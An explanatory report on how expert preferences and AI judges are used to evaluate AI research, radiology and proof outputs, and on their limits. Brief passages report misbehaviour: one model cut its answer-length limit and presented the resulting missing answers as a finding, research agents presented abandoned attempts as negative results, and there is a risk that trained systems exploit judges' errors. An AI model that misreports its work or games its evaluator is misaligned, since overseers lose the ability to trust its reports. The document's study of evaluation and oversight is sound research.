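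A *non-inferiority* study deals with this by setting a margin in advance, the largest loss that users would accept. The new system passes if every value in the 95% interval for the difference is better than that loss. Suppose a hospital will accept an AI system as long as radiologists choose its reports over human ones at least 45% of the time. If the two kinds of report are equally good, the study needs about 785 untied judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that the system meets this limit, before any correction for repeated judgements. With a limit of 40%, it needs about 196.

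The choice of margin can decide the result. In the MAIRA-X study, the share of reports acceptable without changes was 5.3 points lower for the AI than for the originals. A rough calculation that counts each of the 600 cases once and ignores the pairing gives an interval from −9.6 to −1.0. The AI would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. It would be significantly worse than the originals either way, because the interval excludes zero. A developer who chose the margin after seeing these figures could decide whether the AI passed.

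The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do, so different outcomes need different margins. A hospital might tolerate five more reports in a hundred that need a small correction, but not five more with a critical error. The MAIRA-X reviewers marked critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports. When errors are this rare, even a margin of 2 percentage points would let a system pass with an error rate more than 1.5 times the radiologists', and ruling out a smaller increase would take thousands of cases.

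## Whether expert preferences predict real results

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what experts prefer, but it can't show whether the output they prefer will lead to better results. In practice, people treat a preference as a forecast that a research idea will work, that a report will lead to the right treatment, or that a tool will save time. These forecasts can be wrong even when experts agree.

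### How to test a preference

To test whether expert preferences predict results, researchers have to follow both the preferred and the rejected outputs to an experiment, a clinical outcome or later use. Suppose a panel compares 40 pairs of research proposals, and a laboratory carries out only the 40 preferred ones. If 28 succeed, that doesn't show the panel chose well, because 28 of the rejected proposals might have succeeded too.

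Suppose a panel compares 40 pairs of proposals and chooses the one it prefers in each pair. The laboratory can find out how well those choices predict real results only by carrying out all 80 proposals. Suppose both proposals succeed in 13 pairs and both fail in 7. In the other 20 pairs, only one succeeds, and it is the panel's choice 15 times. The panel therefore picked the successful proposal in 75% of those 20 pairs, compared with an expected 50% for a coin toss.

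The people who carry out the proposals shouldn't know which ones the panel liked, since they might work harder on those. They also shouldn't choose their own proposals, because the best researchers might all pick the same kind. This makes a proper test expensive, and few research groups have attempted one.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The clearest test found so far comes from two linked Stanford studies. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research idea each. The ideas were all about *prompting*, or how to instruct a language model, and covered seven topics, including bias, coding and factual accuracy.

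For each human idea, an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and discarded duplicates, leaving about 200. It then compared the remaining ideas in pairs in a tournament. Si picked another set from the agent's output by hand.

All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ideas.

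Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring ideas from 1 to 10. They gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 versus 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

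There were already reasons to doubt that these scores would predict results. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, so they seem to have paid little attention to whether anyone could carry out the idea. They also disagreed often. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or the bottom quarter, compared with 72% on the same measure for reviewers of finished papers on language models at a 2024 conference.

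In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, also blinded, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

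The table gives the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after the experiments.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. Their lead is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent, but not if each of the 43 projects counts once. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project are correlated.

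Some of the drop in the AI ideas' scores could be luck, because the executed ideas began with an overall score of 5.38, while the agent's top-ranked ideas had averaged about 4.85 in the first study. Measured from 4.85, the drop would still be 1.4 points, more than twice the drop for the human ideas.

The reviewers' comments help explain the rest. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that a paper's value would depend entirely on the experimental results. Afterwards, the reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs.

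The AI ideas also included plans that were hard to carry out. One proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas, but no human ideas, lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Leaving those six out barely changed the results, so most of the drop has some other cause.

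### Good averages and poor individual forecasts

The first panel's novelty scores for human ideas gave almost no indication of which ideas the second panel would find novel. The correlation between the two panels' scores for individual ideas was −0.08. The average score hardly changed, from 4.91 to 4.90, but this doesn't show that the reviewers judged individual ideas well.

The overall scores were hardly better, with a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was −0.32, so ideas that excited the first reviewers more tended to excite the second reviewers less. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas. The 95% interval for the correlation between overall scores of AI ideas runs from about −0.5 to 0.3.

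Noisy scores also make a correlation look weaker than it is. A standard correction in psychology assumes

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after),

where reliability is the correlation one would expect between the average scores of two similar panels. If both reliabilities were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.2. The experts may therefore have had more foresight than the figures suggest.

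Whether this counts in the first panel's favor depends on which scores are noisy. If the later scores are noisy, the first panel's predictions look worse than they were. But noise in the earlier scores is a real limitation, because a laboratory that uses one panel to choose projects has only that panel's noisy scores to go on.

The later scores are also opinions. They are better evidence than the first scores because the people giving them had seen experimental results, but nobody waited to see whether other researchers used the methods. Paper reviewing is also unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

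The execution study tested only ideas about prompting, and its AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated with human economics research and reports a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. This agrees with the Stanford result insofar as the ideas were the weaker part, but the experiment was different. A direct replication would require scoring new ideas blind, assigning them at random and carrying them out whether or not the reviewers liked them.

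### Checking whether a novel idea is new

The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point after the experiments, although an experiment can't make an idea less new. Perhaps the second panel recognised more of the methods once it saw them written out in full. Novelty is partly a factual matter that experts can check by searching for earlier work.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford agent, four were examples that the Stanford group had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a program that writes complete research papers.

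The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case.

The authors confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% with the cases where the authors could not be reached. Two of the Stanford group's four published examples were among the confirmed cases. The agent's own check for copying had missed them, which isn't surprising because it discards only about 1% of proposals.

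These results make the high novelty scores less convincing. In the first Stanford study, reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea, and although 80 of their reviews linked to earlier papers, finding an idea's source was not their main task. An expert can honestly rate an idea as novel because they haven't seen it before.

The experts in the plagiarism study checked no human proposals, so the study doesn't show that human ideas are more original. They were told to presume plagiarism and might have found it in human proposals too. The instruction could also have encouraged them to see copying in ordinary similarities, and the authors who confirmed the cases had some interest in claiming credit. A fairer comparison would mix human and AI proposals, hide their sources and have experts search equally hard for precedents for both.

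### Scoring decisions by their results

Another way to evaluate an AI's scientific judgement is to let it make decisions and measure the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for the choice of experiments in AI research. TASTE, a related benchmark, also has models make research choices before anyone knows the results, but scores those choices by expert preference.

Each of the eight tasks is a research problem with a numerical score, such as training a model to perform as well as possible. The system under test decides which experiments to run and how to interpret them. Another AI, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, which separates the quality of the decisions from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and up to 120 hours of real time.

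Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the baseline, which is a harder standard than the average expert's result.

The main measure is a *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needed. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the best expert attempts, though given the interval, its lead could be small. The model's runs cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

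The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The benchmark therefore mostly rewards good combinations of known methods.

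In one part of the study, several models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61 on the study's scale, and chance variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models closed about half of the gap between those two errors. Experts could take the same test, which would show how well they foresee results without anyone having to carry out whole projects.

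Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask other experts which experiments they preferred, so the benchmark can't show whether a blind panel would have recognised Opus 5.5's choices as better. It does show that researchers don't need a panel when they can measure a result within hours and score it clearly.

Much research has no such score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method in a variant of four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this harder version. But a drop is what one would expect if models depend on having a clear target.

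### Open-ended research judged by people who know the answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on open-ended questions, using judges who had already done the research. The questions were central to two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

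Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 for the persona paper and 1 for the tabular paper on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but they tested promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tabular paper, objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after trying only a few. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

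These reviewers had worked on the question for months and knew which approaches had produced results, an advantage the Stanford reviewers lacked before the experiments. Their judgement is therefore closer to an outcome than the Stanford reviewers' was.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they published reviews and other materials so that outsiders could judge. Bias seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. However, the sample is only two questions, and stronger models have come out since.

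On the benchmark of experimental choices, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 (95% interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to the best expert attempts. It did about as well as an expert when it could see a score, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Success on measurable tasks is a poor predictor of success on open-ended ones, even for the same system in the same field.

Kirgis and colleagues also ran a small test of human forecasts, in which 12 collaborators who work on AI research and policy predicted how the agents would do before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and 10 of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix, and the agents fixed all but one themselves.

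### Better than the alternative or good enough to use

Even when experts correctly pick the best output, a buyer or manager may not learn whether using it saves work. The best of several outputs can still need so much correction that it saves none.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The group gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but the group would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

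In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. That mistake undermines the conclusion, no matter how many other criteria the work meets.

A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. A preference study of the same outputs would still have ranked one model first.

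Comparing AI with a human professional makes expert preferences a better guide to real results, but they can still mislead. In GDPval, a test by OpenAI, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals while the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason is that real jobs involve finding the right information and deciding what to do, and whoever prepares a test task has already done part of this.

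A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Suppose a professional's work always scores 7 out of 10, and a client will accept anything that scores 6 or higher. A model's work scores 9 half the time and 3 the other half. The model wins 50% of comparisons, which counts as parity, but the client can use all of the professional's work and only half of the model's.

Radiologists can prefer one source's reports but accept another's more often. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a comparison of reports by a specialised AI model, radiologists and ChatGPT-4Vision. Four radiologists ranked the specialised model's reports highest in 60% of cases. But they accepted 70.5% of its reports as they stood, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports.

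### What a clinical trial would add

In one case from that study, the AI report correctly identified a broken collarbone missing from the radiologist's report, but it also described a collapsed lung that wasn't there. A radiologist comparing the two reports has to decide which error is worse. In a hospital, the patient's treatment would depend on whether the radiologist checking the draft noticed the false finding.

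A *prospective* trial, which follows new patients instead of reviewing old cases, could measure this. Researchers would randomly decide which X-rays come with an AI draft, then record how long radiologists take and which errors remain in the final reports. According to AuntMinnie, the specialised model's developers planned prospective studies next.

The acceptance rate alone can't predict the time saved. If q is the share of drafts that a radiologist accepts, the average time per report is

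q × time to check an acceptable draft + (1 − q) × time to check and correct a faulty one.

Suppose a report takes three minutes to write from scratch, and the acceptance rate q is 70.5%. If an acceptable draft takes one minute and a faulty one takes four, the average is 1.9 minutes, and the AI saves over a third of the time. If careful checking raises those times to two and five minutes, the average is 2.9 minutes and the saving almost disappears. Expert preferences and the acceptance rate could be the same in both cases.

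Saving checking time also conflicts with safety. A radiologist who trusts the drafts will check them faster and probably miss more false findings. A trial that measured only reading time could therefore make the drafts look best where radiologists read them least carefully, so trials need to count errors as well. The Flamingo-CXR and MAIRA-X studies did count errors, but their radiologists had been asked to look for mistakes, so the conditions differed from those of a busy shift.

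### When the practitioner is the user

One could argue that a practitioner's preference needs no further test when that practitioner will use the output. If a forecaster finds a rainfall map hard to read, or an oncologist finds a report tiresome, that is already a drawback. Practitioners may also stop using a system they dislike, however accurate it is.

The reply is right about qualities that only the user can judge, such as whether a report is pleasant to read. The oncologists in the Rad AI study could hardly be mistaken about that. But practitioners usually act for someone else. If an oncologist prefers a report because it is easier to follow, and that report leaves out a tumour, the patient is harmed.

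A brief comparison can also be a poor guide to what the same practitioners will want later. In the Stanford studies, average excitement about AI ideas fell from 5.65 to 3.90 once reviewers had results to look at. Excitement is as personal a judgement as any in those studies, so by this argument it should have needed no checking. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, but excitement about the human ideas stayed at about the same level even though their reviewers changed too.

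The systems people use in their work are a better measure of what they want than the preferences they state in a study, because a bad choice affects their own work. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. A hospital or weather office could collect similar evidence by offering two systems for a few months and recording which one people open and how much they change its output.

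The second Stanford study could have done something similar. Its 43 researchers were free to keep developing their projects afterwards, and Si and colleagues mention that several turned them into papers. By then each researcher had spent around a hundred hours on one idea and knew it far better than any reviewer. Comparing how many continued with AI ideas and how many with human ones would be a useful way to measure their preferences.

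## Using AI judges to extend expert judgement

Experts can compare only a small share of what AI systems produce. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence in 988 cases. It included hypotheses extracted from the experts' reports behind the cases as a sixteenth entrant. Comparing every pair of entrants on every case would take 118,560 comparisons (120 pairs × 988 cases). Experts made 1,500, and the main ranking came from an AI judge.

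Researchers usually start by having experts compare a few hundred or a few thousand outputs. They give the same outputs to an AI judge and measure how closely it agrees with the experts. If necessary, they change the judge's instructions or show it examples of expert decisions. Once it agrees well enough with expert decisions it hasn't been shown, they use it to judge the remaining outputs and those of any new systems.

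In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 blind expert judgements of literature reviews. Existing AI judges ranked the systems quite differently from the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The researchers then built a judge that sees expert decisions on similar topics before making its own, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

### What counts as good agreement

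How closely an AI judge can agree with experts depends on how much the experts agree with one another. If two experts agree on 70% of comparisons, no judge can agree with each of them 95% of the time, because the experts would then have to agree with each other at least 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare how well the judge and a single expert predict the other experts' answers.

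*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether that expert or the judge is closer to the rest. But it requires the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human answers for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's answer and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the disagreement, 1 − alpha, reliably rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.34.

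Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The number rose to 95 when each model used whichever of five prompting techniques suited it best. The second figure is probably too high, since five attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Some recent AI judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the weakest judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43.

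The agreement between experts can itself be too uncertain to use as a benchmark for an AI judge. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts scored 60 records of AI agents planning experiments. Their average scores for each model had a correlation of 0.60, but the 95% interval ran from −0.26 to 0.91, so matching this figure would not show whether a judge was good. The comparison was clearer for individual records. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and of 0.41 and 0.54 with the judge's scores, although the intervals for these correlations overlapped.

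### Matching scores and matching rankings

An AI judge can give scores close to the experts' and still be bad at telling which output they prefer. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, who each wrote a first version and a revision. Human reviewers and four AI judges scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

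The researchers compared each AI judge and each individual reviewer with the average of the human panel. For rankings, they used *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

| Compared with the human panel | Average score error | Tau | Same best proposal |
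|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.02 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 60% |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen matched the panel's scores about as closely as a single reviewer did, but Qwen's rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. Each question had 3.5 proposals on average, and Qwen picked the panel's favourite about as often as random guessing would. Claude had the largest score error because its scores were 0.83 points too low on average, yet it picked the panel's favourite more often than any other judge.

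An invented example with three proposals shows how this can happen:

| Proposal | Expert panel | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Z | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Average error | | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Judge 1 has a low error but reverses the experts' ranking. Judge 2 scores every proposal one point too low but ranks them exactly as the experts do. Judge 3 has the lowest error because it avoids large errors by giving every proposal the same middling score.

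Researchers can correct Judge 2 by adding a point to every score, but no such adjustment would correct the other two judges. A laboratory that wants to fund the best proposal should therefore test how well a judge ranks proposals. Accurate scores matter more when each proposal has to reach a fixed standard.

The study's benchmark for human reviewers is probably too high, because each reviewer was compared with a panel average that included their own scores. In a panel of three, a reviewer is only two thirds as far from the panel average as from the average of the other two. Even if all three scored at random, each one's scores would correlate with the panel average at about 0.58. The study's figure for real reviewers is also 0.58, so depending on the size of the panels, it may reflect little real agreement. GPT-4.1's rankings may therefore be closer to human standards than the table suggests,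 but Qwen's tau of 0.02 is poor by any benchmark.

### Agreement in different fields

Zhong and colleagues recruited two or three experts in each of three fields and compared the experts' ranking of 16 models with the judge's. Tau was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so the judge and the experts ordered about two pairs differently in finance and about 28 in biomedicine. The top three models in biomedicine were the same in both rankings, but the experts ranked one model sixth that the judge ranked fifteenth.

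The paper's main text attributes the low biomedical figure to "interdisciplinary noise", but its appendix says the analysis did not isolate the cause. A shortage of data probably contributed. The experts' win rates for the biomedical models all match fractions with small denominators, such as 90.9% (10/11) and 5.9% (1/17), which suggests that most models had fewer than 20 decisive comparisons. With 15 comparisons, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 25 percentage points, which makes the ranking so uncertain that even a perfect judge would disagree with it.

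Zhong and colleagues also report an overall tau of 0.90, but a biomedical company that relied on that figure would trust the judge too much. Researchers need enough expert comparisons in each field where they plan to use an AI judge.

Researchers should also test the judge with the same kind of question they will use later. Zhong and colleagues' judge ranked the set of hypotheses from the experts' reports eighth out of 31 entries when it compared sets in pairs, but first when it scored each set separately. Most of the separate scores were above 4 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good sets from very good ones.

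### Asking experts about disputed outputs

An expert's opinion can't show which of two judges is better when the judges agree, so Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, focused on outputs where their two judges disagreed. In each task, an AI agent had an hour to reproduce one figure from a published paper without seeing the original. Both judges ran on GPT-5.5, but one had a marking scheme written for each task, while the other had the same general instructions every time.

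The researchers chose ten tasks on which the judges disagreed especially strongly. Nineteen experts ranked six attempts per task without knowing which system had made them, giving 76 rankings. When the judges put two attempts in opposite orders, the experts agreed with the marking-scheme judge 63% of the time. This is weak evidence that that judge was better, since the difference from an even split was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

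| Rankings compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the marking-scheme judge | 0.66 |
| Two experts | 0.30 |
| Marking-scheme judge and experts | 0.19 |
| General judge and experts | 0.15 |

The marking-scheme judge agreed with itself much more than the experts agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it more accurate, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Falck and colleagues' claim that their judge "reliably captures human taste" is stronger than these results support. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks, since the team chose these ten for being contentious.

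### Grading proofs automatically

Mathematical proofs are a better test of accuracy, because experts can usually agree on a mark. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a dataset of three AI models' attempts at 145 competition problems. Five experts with national olympiad or similar experience marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

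The best automated grader gave OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, ran it five times on each proof, and took the median mark. Its average error was 0.93 points, 77.7% of its marks were within a point of the experts', and its tau was 0.54. A single run of o3 without the solution or the scheme had an average error of 1.68 points.

The experts and the grader had used the same marking schemes, which another AI model had written. When the researchers gave the grader a different scheme, its accuracy fell. Part of the agreement therefore came from the shared schemes, and an independent panel might agree with the grader less.

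Ma and colleagues also tested whether the grader could choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 new problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the proofs that experts had marked highest. A version that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. So the grader was good at finding a strong proof, although its individual marks were often wrong. When it was too generous, it often gave credit for sophisticated methods even though the proof's central claims were false, or treated a fatal error as a small gap. Those mistakes would matter more for correctness verdicts like First Proof's than for choosing the best proof.

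### How a tested judge can still go wrong

A judge may favour work by its own family of models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the competition proofs, it gave its own proofs 1.42 points more than the experts did and o3's proofs 0.09 points less, a difference of about 1.5 points in its own favour. The other two graders tested this way also overrated Gemini's proofs relative to o3's, by about 0.7 points, so perhaps half of the difference arose because Gemini's faulty proofs looked convincing to any grader. The rest looks like favouritism. In *InsightPro*, all 72 ideas came from the same model family as the best judge, so the expert check couldn't show whether that judge would prefer them to ideas from another family.

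The bias can extend to work that people wrote with AI. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, GPT-4.1's average score was 0.13 points higher for proposals by teams that used AI than for those by all-human teams, while the human panel gave both groups the same average. This evidence is only suggestive because the two groups mostly worked on different questions and the contrast between GPT-4.1 and the panel was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

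Judges can also share blind spots. The two judges in *Beyond Accuracy* ranked models almost identically, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 on two measures, but their agreement with experts on individual records was much lower. This is partly because averaging over many records removes noise. But judges trained on similar text may also miss the same errors, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

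A judge that was accurate during testing may become less accurate as systems improve. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overrated poor proofs by about 1.7 points and gave good proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with those materials. Suppose a judge makes errors of exactly that size, and experts would give poor proofs 1 point and good proofs 6. If an old system writes 80% poor proofs and a new one writes 80% good proofs, the true average rises from 2 to 5, but the judge's average rises only from 3.2 to 4.7. The judge misses half of the improvement, and subtracting the error measured on the old system would not correct this.

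The risk is greater when developers train a system to score well with the judge, because the system may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training on experts' approval carries a similar risk. Falck and colleagues used their marking-scheme judge to train an agent called Faraday. The same judge then scored Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of new ones. The researchers took some precautions, such as hiding the marking schemes from the agent and letting the judge inspect and rerun the agent's code.

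The researchers also asked experts to rank Faraday's attempts against those of the other two systems. Experts put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with about a third expected by chance. This is good evidence that training improved more than the judge's score. But the rankings included only attempts where the judge gave Faraday a clear lead, so they can't show how often experts would prefer Faraday overall. The researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they had not tested the judge against experts on the longer and invented tasks, where it again favoured Faraday.

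### Checking the judge

The easiest check is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. In Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues did this with 500 comparisons for each of 11 judges. Ten gave the same verdict both times in 71% to 93% of comparisons, but GPT-4o did so in only 45%. Zhong and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts to cancel position bias.

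Researchers should also keep a sample of expert decisions that they never use to write the judge's instructions or choose its examples. They need to add new decisions whenever they test a very different system. This sample can also correct the judge's overall result:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all cases + (experts' win rate − judge's win rate on the shared sample).

Suppose an AI judge prefers a new system in 62% of 2,000 cases. In a random sample of 100 of those cases, the judge prefers it in 60 and the experts prefer it in 52. The corrected win rate is 62 + (52 − 60) = 54%.

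The correction has its own margin of error, which depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Using only the 100 expert decisions would give a margin of about 10 percentage points. If the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of cases, this simple correction still has a margin of about 9 points, so the judge's 1,900 extra verdicts add very little. With 95% agreement, the margin is roughly 5 points. A judge that is right most of the time may therefore save much less expert work than its agreement rate suggests.

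Experts' remaining time is best spent on cases where two judges disagree, or where one judge changes its verdict when the order changes. But they should also see a random sample of the other cases. Suppose two judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and experts check all 200 along with 100 of the other 800. If they side with the main judge on 63% of the disputed cases and 90% of the others, its overall agreement with them is

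0.2 × 63% + 0.8 × 90% = 84.6%.

If experts checked only the disputed cases, the judge would look much worse than it is. The experts would also miss any error that both judges make, because they can find those errors only by checking cases where the judges agree.

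## Overseeing scientific assistants that outperform their judges

Comparing an AI judge with experts works only if the experts recognise errors, and with a superhuman assistant they often won't. An expert may read dozens of good answers before meeting a bad one, and the errors that remain tend to be subtle. When both answers in a pair look right, the expert can choose between them only on other grounds, such as clarity.

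### When experts miss errors

Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and system B 80%, independently of each other, but B writes better. Experts compare the two systems' answers in pairs. If they see an error in only one answer, they choose the other. If they see no difference in correctness, they choose B's better-written answer 70% of the time. The table shows the expected results for 100 pairs.

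| | Experts catch every error | Experts catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where they flag only A | 8 | 2.8 |
| Pairs where they flag only B | 18 | 5.8 |
| Pairs where they see no difference | 74 | 91.4 |
| Share of all pairs in which they prefer A | 40% | 33% |
| Share preferring A when they flag exactly one | 69% | 67% |

Experts who catch every error prefer A in the 18 pairs where only B is wrong, and in 30% of the 74 pairs where they see no difference:

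18 + 0.3 × 74 = 40.

So experts who never miss an error still prefer the less accurate system in 60% of pairs. This is reasonable because both answers are right in most of those pairs, and the experts choose the clearer one. It would be a mistake to read A's 40% win rate as evidence that A is less accurate.

If the experts catch only 30% of errors, A's share falls to 33%. If they catch none, it falls to 30%, which reflects the writing alone. A's share also falls when errors are rarer, even if the experts catch them all. If A were right 99% of the time and B 98%, B would still make twice as many errors as A, but the experts would prefer A in only 31% of pairs.

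The pairs in which experts flag exactly one answer are a better guide to accuracy. A wins 69% of these when the experts catch every error and 67% when they catch 30% of errors, so the result hardly depends on how observant they are. But the number of such pairs falls from 26 in 100 to about 9 in 100 when experts catch only 30% of errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage, a study would need about 195 pairs if the experts catch every error and about 725 if they catch 30%, before adjusting for the design effect.

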